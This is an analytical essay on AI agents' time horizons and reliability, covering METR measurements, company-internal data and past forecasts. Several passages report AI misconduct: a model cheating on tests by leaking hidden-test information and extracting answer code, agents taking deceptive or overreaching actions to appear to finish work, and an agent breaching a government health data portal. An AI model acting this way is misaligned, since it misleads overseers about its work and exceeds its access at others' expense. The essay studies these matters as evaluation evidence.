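Training that rewards a model for passing a check can also reward it for passing without doing the work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

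In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes that how often a model cheats can depend on METR's prompts and scaffold as well as on the model itself.

Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how these runs were counted. Xinzhiyuan's Chinese-language article *OpenAI caught in a cheating scandal* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if every exploit counts as a failure and 270 hours if every exploit counts as a success, with uncertainty ranging from 5 to 11,400 hours. At the lower figure, Sol would have been no better than Claude Opus 4.6 was four months earlier, while at the higher figure it could have done more than six weeks of work.

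The range is so wide because Sol was near the limit of what the task set could measure. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length that few or no tasks reach. The estimate then depends on a few runs, and rescoring them changes the estimate a lot.

Opus 4.6 had already come close to that limit. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. These results are better evidence than the 12-hour figure that the model could sometimes do a day's work, because they don't depend on the curve.

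Small statistical choices also matter more near the limit. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected recent models most, which lowered their 50% horizons by up to 20%. So the January figures for the newest models in the table above are probably a little too high.

### How accurate are the human times?

METR's January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 had estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all 228 tasks in the set lacked valid human timings.

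METR's time horizon calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even if it comes from one or two successful attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty back in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider.

Failed human attempts had a larger effect. If four people attempt a task and only the fastest finishes, recording that person's time makes the task look easier than it was. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR may be underestimating agents in this respect.

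People also differ a lot in how fast they work. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change how fast the horizon grows.

An error of that size would shift the date for Devin by only about five months, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings at 4.3 months each. The eight-hour horizon might then have arrived in mid-2025 or mid-2026 instead of around the start of 2026.

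ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the error would grow with the length of the task. That could change the doubling time.

### Is every doubling worth the same?

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to five hours, which is also a tenfold rise. They estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students.

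Researchers found that tasks taking a person two minutes were hardly easier for AI models than tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. The first tenfold rise in task length was therefore much easier for the models than the second.

This matters for Devin because GPT-4, the starting point, had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes about seven doublings, and about three of them come before 30 minutes, where a small improvement in a model was enough to make its horizon much longer. A sceptic could reasonably have expected progress to slow once models reached the harder tasks.

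Growth in the models' time horizons did not slow after the early, easier gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already past that stage, had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which is about 3.6 doublings at little more than three months each.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the estimates followed almost the same path as METR's horizons. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their method was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. Horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, so the figure for GPT-4 is one of the less certain starting points.

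### Does the trend apply outside METR's tasks?

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. A critic in Transformer, an AI publication, argues that this adds little support because errors that all the benchmarks share would not cancel out. According to the critic, many of the other benchmarks also rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans and contain similarly unrealistic tasks, and AI companies tune their models to do well on them.

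The criticism is stronger against the length of the horizons than against their trend. Tuning could make a model look more capable on tests than at work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports far shorter horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. It is harder to explain the whole trend this way, because tuning can't account for the compiler and the browser, which were much larger than the tasks in METR's set.

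In some fields, a time horizon may not mean much. METR found that the time a person needs to answer a question about a video barely predicts whether a model can answer it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study that found a similar result for a broad range of paid work. For those jobs, knowing that agents can do two-hour tasks would tell you little about which tasks they can do, even if the agents were improving quickly.

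The trend is also more reliable for the past than for the future. METR compared straight-line, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth for models up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted best. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of the January 2026 data, found four growth curves that fit equally well. The curves are close together for the years since GPT-4 but diverge widely in their forecasts. The two-year delay for Devin holds under any of them, while the 2028 date for Auto-GPT's businesses depends on which curve is right.

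## Has reliability risen as fast as the length of task agents can finish?

On METR's tests, the length of task that agents can finish 80% of the time has grown at about the same rate as the length they can finish half the time. In early 2026, agents that could finish about half of day-long software tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour. But agents do much worse at the jobs companies give them, and low reliability is only part of the reason.

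### How far apart are the 50% and 80% horizons?

The table uses the data behind METR's website as of October 2026, collected in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column shows the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Confidence interval for the 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 21 to 105 minutes | 6.0 |
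| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 32 to 132 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 27 to 170 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 52 to 159 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 24 to 109 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.6 to 6.7 hours | 5.6 |

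The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon shows no clear trend. On METR's older set of tasks, it was 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.6 stands out with a ratio of ten, but its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours, so its true ratio could easily be half that. According to Metavert, METR judged in May 2026 that AI companies' unreleased models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80%, which gives a ratio of at least four.

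METR fits a separate curve to each model, so success can fall faster with task length for some models than for others. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version in which success falls at the same rate for all 26 models, which gives every model the same ratio. On 11 of 12 measures, the simpler version was better at predicting results left out of the fitting. The true ratios may still differ, but METR's data are too noisy to show it reliably. The apparent improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could easily be chance.

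The uncertainty ErnestScribbler examined in how long humans take on the tasks matters less here. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, both horizons would double, but their ratio would stay the same.

The true ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may be slightly smaller than the table suggests, because cheating is a bigger problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Counting those runs as successes would raise the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon.

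### A delay of about ten months

Reliability can keep improving while the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant. If the 50% horizon is always five times the 80% horizon, both double about every four months. The 80% horizon then reaches any given length log₂ 5, or 2.3, doublings after the 50% horizon does, a delay of about ten months. The delay would be eight and a half months if the ratio were four, and 14 months if it were ten.

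The published figures fit this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025, and GPT-5.2 had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes ten months later.

Agents also become more reliable at tasks of a fixed length. On a curve like METR's with a ratio of five, each doubling of the horizon multiplies an agent's odds of success by about 1.8. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 88% after one doubling and 93% after two. Reaching 99% would take 5.4 doublings, or nearly two years. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

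Meanwhile, the jobs that need close supervision are getting longer. Opus 4.5 succeeded 50% to 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 50 minutes to five hours, while Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of three to 17 hours. Somebody has to find the failures, and 17 hours of work usually takes longer to check than five.

### Studies that measure reliability directly

The 80% horizon measures reliability imperfectly because it averages over many tasks and doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at any one of them. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success, testing 14 models on GAIA and τ-bench and calculating 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

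Their measure of consistency may make progress look slower than it was, because an agent that improves from succeeding one time in ten to nine times in ten gets the same score. This objection doesn't apply to their other three dimensions. An agent that is confident about its wrong answers, for example, is a problem for its user at any success rate.

The study also came out in early 2026, before several much stronger models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports more encouraging results since then. The share of its business tasks that a model would complete in all 20 attempts rose from about 12% for GPT-5.2 to 47% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released within a year of GPT-5.2.

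GPT-5.2 had already completed most of those tasks at least once, so few were left for later models to complete for the first time. Most of the improvement must have come from completing the same tasks more reliably. A fourfold rise in less than a year makes it hard to argue that reliability is stuck, although a business still couldn't rely on Astra for more than half of the tasks.

### What OpenAI and Google report about their own work

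Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a way to grade the result. AI companies also give agents ordinary work, and some have begun to publish how the agents perform.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, contains data on how its researchers use coding agents. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

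The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model for its users. Computing for the heaviest users' agents at OpenAI still cost as much as $23,000 a day, so the company evidently thinks the successes are worth paying for.

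Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. However, several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work.

Google said about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret because steering could mean rewriting half the code or typing one sentence, but it does show that few changes went from request to finished code without human involvement.

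Success rates like these are a poor guide to how fast agents are improving, because people give harder work to better agents. A team that asked for one-line fixes in January and whole features in October could record the same success rate in both months.

### Are METR's horizons 33 times too long?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the companies' internal data prove that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that METR's method would give horizons at 80% success that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He finds larger gaps, of 111 and 114 times, for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research.

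Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon must therefore be about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. The ratios of 33 and 41 are smaller because they compare each company's data with an estimate for matching models, which works out at six to seven hours. They are also fairer, since OpenAI's staff can't be expected to get the results of a competitor's model.

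#### An estimate instead of a measurement

Naam estimated those six or seven hours from newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, because METR's published 80% horizons stop at Mythos Preview. The relationship between the index and METR's horizons may not hold for models METR has not tested.

A more cautious comparison avoids extrapolation and uses the 80% horizon of 54 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. OpenAI had stronger models by the autumn, yet its internal horizon was about 12 minutes, still less than a quarter as long. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.4 is 24 minutes.

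#### Impossible tasks

In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some of the tasks might be impossible. The last objection could make a big difference. METR can check that its tasks have solutions, but an employee may ask an agent to do something impossible, as Answer.AI's tester did with Railway.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on tasks that can be done. The table shows how its horizons would shrink if some share of the tasks at every length were impossible.

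| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 19% | 5.7 hours | 4 minutes |

If 19% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is about 33 times shorter, even though the agent is just as capable. At 20%, there would be no 80% horizon. An 80% horizon measured on uncontrolled office work therefore depends heavily on how many of the tasks are impossible.

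But impossible tasks would cut the 50% horizon by less than half. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their internal 50% horizon is probably around two hours. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. If OpenAI's researchers were mostly using Astra or something similar, the gap is well over tenfold, far too large for impossible tasks to explain.

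This also means unreliability can't be the main reason for Naam's gap. If agents could do the same work as on METR's tests, only less consistently, the length of task they complete half the time should be roughly the same in both sets of data.

#### Whose hours?

A better explanation is that the two datasets may measure task hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project. In its original paper on time horizons, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve a small set of issues in METR's own code.

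If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own staff would need, 12 minutes of their work could take an outsider between one and 3.6 hours. Most of METR's 80% horizons for early 2026 models are in or near that range. The staff's greater familiarity with the work could therefore explain most of the 33-fold gap, though the contractors' figures come from too few issues to be sure.

OpenAI's hours also may not measure how long the tasks take humans. Fortune described the tasks in the September data by how long they took the agents, though that may just be loose wording. If the description is accurate, the tasks would take people longer, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete. Naam's ratio would then be too high for another reason.

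Naam is right that a manager shouldn't read METR's chart as showing how many hours of an employee's work an agent can take over, and METR gives the same warning on its website. His ratios are much weaker evidence that the trend is wrong, because a constant ratio between insiders and outsiders would leave the doubling time unchanged.

His claim about growth casts more doubt on the trend. He writes that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But four months covers only about one doubling on that trend, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks during that time. A year or two of such data would be much more informative.

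#### Is Anthropic different?

Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI about its internal use of agents. METR investigated Anthropic directly and found that the capabilities of the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR also concluded that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

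Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from computing power and better methods. If computing power grew at its usual rate, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because the easiest discoveries come first.

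Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. Neither number is a measurement, since Cotra's depends on a very simple economic model and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. METR's report is stronger evidence, although Anthropic had most of what METR found most informative removed from the public version.

Agents could speed up work a lot without being reliable on their own. A researcher who can quickly spot a bad result may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time, as the arithmetic for Devin showed. So OpenAI's short internal horizon and Anthropic's faster progress can both be true, even if the two companies' agents are equally good.

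### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that people were paid to do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video game development and data analysis. Half of the projects took a freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

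The best agent in the first tests, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. According to figures Vonk reported, Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 17.9%, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, 13 months after the first tests.

Fable 5.2's 41% score is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that software can grade, because these projects are long, people judge the results, and many of them are not programming jobs. But the agent still fails at most of the projects, and the score doesn't show how consistent it is. It might fail on a second attempt at some of the projects it completed once.

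Results were less favourable when Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

The two results may differ because an employee's job is harder to describe than a freelancer's. A freelance brief has to contain most of what a stranger needs to know, while an employee at a research organisation learns over months what colleagues already believe, which sources they distrust and what counts as a finished report.

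### Is the problem length, missing context or the lack of a checkable answer?

Length alone doesn't stop the best agents from finishing a task. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that current agents can complete such tasks even when a person would need weeks. An agent can run its version beside the original and compare the outputs, so it finds its mistakes as it works.

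METR found that agents could complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as finding security weaknesses or making a program faster. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

#### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that software cannot grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers rated none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

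Reading and scoring an argument may not be a long job, so the philosophical task suggests that agents can fall short even without tracking dozens of steps. But the test is narrow, and philosophers disagree about which arguments are good.

Models have improved at designing tests. According to Newsroom America, METR rated performance a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Either way, METR's staff still wouldn't use the designs, so reaching the bar evidently doesn't make a design useful.

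Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read and rate each answer, which costs far more than running an automatic test, and they may apply different standards from one year to the next.

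#### Separating the causes

Agents look worse without an automatic check partly because these checks miss some faults. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use.

Missing context seems to matter separately from how the work is checked. In OSWorld 2.0, software checks the final result, but the best agents complete only about a third of the standard tasks, many of which leave out information or change it partway through. Fable 5.2 completes slightly more than a third of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work and the brief supplies most of the context. This comparison is only suggestive because the two benchmarks cover such different work.

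Missing context may also explain why agents failed at about three-quarters of OpenAI's complex inference coding tasks, even though developers can test such code for correct output and speed. The code belongs to a large private system that OpenAI's engineers know and the model has to learn from scratch, though it may have been difficult for other reasons.

Both problems get worse as tasks get longer. An agent that misunderstands what a colleague wants can waste ten minutes on a short task or two days on a long one, and without a check nobody may notice until the end. The agent may even hide the problem. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the work or appear to have completed it. A customer who can't check the answer can't easily tell such a result from a real success.

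An experiment could show how much each cause contributes. Researchers could give agents the same company jobs with a colleague's notes on the project, with tests to run along the way, with both, and with neither. Repeating this for jobs of one hour, one day and one week would show whether length still matters once the agent has the context and checks that employees normally have.

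## Do the failed launches show that AI progress is usually overestimated?

Agents still do much worse at ordinary company work than on benchmarks, and from 2023 to 2025 their makers repeatedly promised more than they delivered. It is tempting to conclude that people usually overestimate AI. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Prominent agents fell short of their launch promises.
2. A launch promise is a prediction about AI.
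3. So predictions about AI tend to run too high.

The products fell short, but not always because of AI. The Ai Pin would have overheated whatever model it used. Treating a launch promise as a prediction is a bigger flaw in the argument.

### What a broken promise is evidence of

A launch promise describes a product that exists or will ship within months, while a forecast is about what will be possible by a later date, whoever builds it. The same person can overstate what today's product does and underestimate what agents will do in two years. Wu's description of Devin in March 2024 was far too generous, but a forecast that month that agents would complete half of all day-long software tasks within two years would have been right. Even the trend METR published a year later implied a date almost a year too late.

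Makers also have reasons to promise too much. A bold launch brings press coverage, advance orders and investment before anyone can test the product. Makers would lose sales immediately if they described it modestly, and false claims do them little harm until customers complain.

A broken promise doesn't show that informed people expected too much, because they may have given the promise little weight. A company's claim is informative only if the company would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose an observer thinks a new agent has a 20% chance of working as advertised, and that the company would run the same advertisement 90% of the time if the agent worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the advertisement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the observer's estimate to only 27%. If the agent then fails, the observer has little to revise. Mowshowitz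 was similarly cautious about Devin, assuming its demonstrations were cherry-picked.

AI companies test their models before releasing them, so their leaders know things that outsiders don't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. For the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected within six months tended to arrive within six to 18. The general public had expected too little progress, and so had superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

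Auto-GPT, Devin, the Pin and the R1 are also famous partly because they disappointed. A list of failed launches can't show what share of agents failed, because it leaves out the rest, including modest launches that went well. Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, as a limited research preview in February 2025. By September it was earning more than $500 million a year, according to a figure quoted in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Revenue doesn't measure reliability, but few people would call the launch overhyped.

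A fairer sample would include every recorded forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That record is mediocre, but it doesn't show whether the errors came from overestimating or underestimating AI progress.

### Forecasts with a date and a number

At the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how far AI would progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results, which shows whether they had overestimated or underestimated progress.

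| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
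| Americans who call computers and technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and revenue, and were almost exactly right on the other two. Their revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure, the growth rates many of them assumed would have given at most about $19 billion, still far too low.

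AI Digest found most of these participants through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They should have been more likely than the general public to overestimate AI.

An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI Digest's forecasters, by contrast, underestimated revenue.

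The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve such a problem in 2025, which was about nine months too early.

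This doesn't show that forecasts about AI are always too low. Progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, so anyone extending an older, slower trend would have predicted too little. Only a year earlier, optimists had expected progress sooner than it came. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by then. Models reached it about half a year later.

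### Altman and Marcus on 2025

In a January 2025 blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Sam Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. This prediction is hard to score because "may" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* treats the forecast as a failure. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had said ChatGPT would soon do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport is right about this kind of work. Operator did it unreliably, and AI Futures Project found that Operator's more advanced successors also struggled to attract users in 2025. Newport's verdict seems too harsh for programming, since companies were already paying a lot for Claude Code.

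Altman's forecast fits 2026 better. According to Anthropic figures cited in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Claude led 26% of the company's measured work on developing models in August, up from under 1% in February, though researchers still set the tasks and supervised them. Benaich invests in AI companies and Anthropic sells Claude, but if the figures are accurate, a rise that large would be a material change in a company's output. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth. The forecast was therefore about a year early for software and AI research, and it is still early for most other work.

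Later in January 2025, however, Altman told fans to lower their expectations amid rumours that OpenAI had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), Fortune (2025) reported. That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived and that he expected systems capable of new insights in 2026. Mathematical results from 2026 support that forecast.

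Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made the opposite forecast in the same month. In *Review of past predictions*, he wrote with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", "except possibly in very narrow use ...". Operator's purchase of $31 eggs and Answer.AI's month with Devin both fit that description. So does GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which succeeded in all 20 attempts on only about 12% of business tasks.

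Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, maintained this view in mid-2025. At the end of the year, he scored his own 17 high-confidence forecasts and counted 16 as correct, including the one on agents. Many of the 17 were forecasts of no change, which are usually safe over 12 months. Still, he was right about agents, unless programming is too broad a field to count as a narrow use.

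Marcus's list for 2026 contained no new forecast about agents. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that 2025 would become known as the peak of an AI bubble. The bubble prediction looks doubtful because OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, although share prices can fall while revenue grows. Todd also recalls Marcus calling a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". Schmidt had predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made in 2026. Judging the agents of 2025 well did not help Marcus judge how fast AI would improve.

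### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, objected to people calling 2025 the year of agents. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "more accurately described as the decade of agents" (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

Karpathy compared agents with an employee or intern and said the agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and couldn't remember what someone had told them. "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues," he said, though he admitted the number came from intuition. He still used coding agents every day and found them impressive.

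He revised his view of programming within months. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to Ifeng's Chinese-language article *Karpathy: Only 5,000 people have seen AI's real abilities* (2026). In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March he wrote hardly any code himself. He now works for Anthropic, which sells agents, but he changed his mind before joining in May.

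Nobody can fully judge a ten-year forecast after little more than a year, but this one was years too pessimistic about programming. It may prove more accurate for agents that could replace an employee in any office job, since even the newest models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Karpathy has since suggested why people disagree so much about agents. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report on his October 2026 post, he estimates that about 20 million people make heavy use of the best commercial models in fields such as programming and mathematics. Developers concentrate on those fields because the results are easy to check and worth a lot of money. The one to two billion people who occasionally use a free chatbot see much less of the improvement. The numbers are rough guesses, but a programmer and a lawyer could honestly judge the same forecast about agents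 differently.

### The clumsy agents of *AI 2027*

A forecast of rapid AI progress can also include failed products. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Yet it predicted that agents in the middle of 2025 would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". Companies would advertise them as personal assistants that could do tasks such as ordering a burrito, but few people would use them. Coding agents, meanwhile, would start to save their users hours or even days.

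AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged this passage broadly accurate in February 2026 and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, however, argued in July 2025 that agents were already late. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the best computer-use score exceeded the scenario's projection for August, but that agents did not reach that score until October.

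The scenario's numbers were mostly too high. It predicted that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project estimated that progress across all the scenario's measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was an exception, exceeding the predicted $18 billion a year by about $2 billion.

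The group moved its forecast dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved them earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. The milestone is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

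Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they all expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. This is close to their original scenario, although when they published it, 2027 was only their most likely year and their median dates were later.

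Marcus and *AI 2027* both expected agents in 2025 to be unreliable and heavily advertised, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The failed launches don't count against *AI 2027*'s forecast of faster progress, because it predicted them.

### Does unreliable mean harmless?

The failure of ChaosGPT is almost no evidence that agents that can't do the work people give them also can't do much damage. ChaosGPT was a copy of Auto-GPT that a user told to destroy humanity in 2023. It searched the web for powerful weapons, saved notes about a Soviet nuclear bomb and posted on Twitter, and it harmed nobody. A person with only a search engine, a folder of notes and a Twitter account would have failed too. Auto-GPT also had trouble writing a three-page website, so its failure at a much harder goal was unsurprising.

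In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach happened even though agents like OpenAI's were still failing at many ordinary office tasks that summer.

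One can reasonably argue that weak agents do limited damage, because a large-scale attack is a long task with many steps that depend on one another and people trying to stop it. Small error rates would ruin an attack like this just as they ruin other long tasks. The minor effects in Australia are consistent with this, since getting into a system is only one step towards doing serious harm with it.

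An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would be useless to an employer, who needs it to succeed nearly every time. An intruder needs only one success, so the same agent could well break into a system if it could try a few hundred times. A defender may notice the early attempts, but many copies of the agent can run against many targets, and not every defender is watching.

Unreliable agents can also cause harm without being skilled or having a harmful goal. One published a secret access key during an OSWorld 2.0 task. Such mistakes do more damage as people give agents access to more accounts, even if each agent makes fewer of them.

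How well an agent does office work is also a poor guide to how well it can hack. Hacking gives quick feedback, as programming does, because an agent that tries to log in to a server immediately learns whether it succeeded. METR found that the long projects agents could complete included finding security weaknesses.

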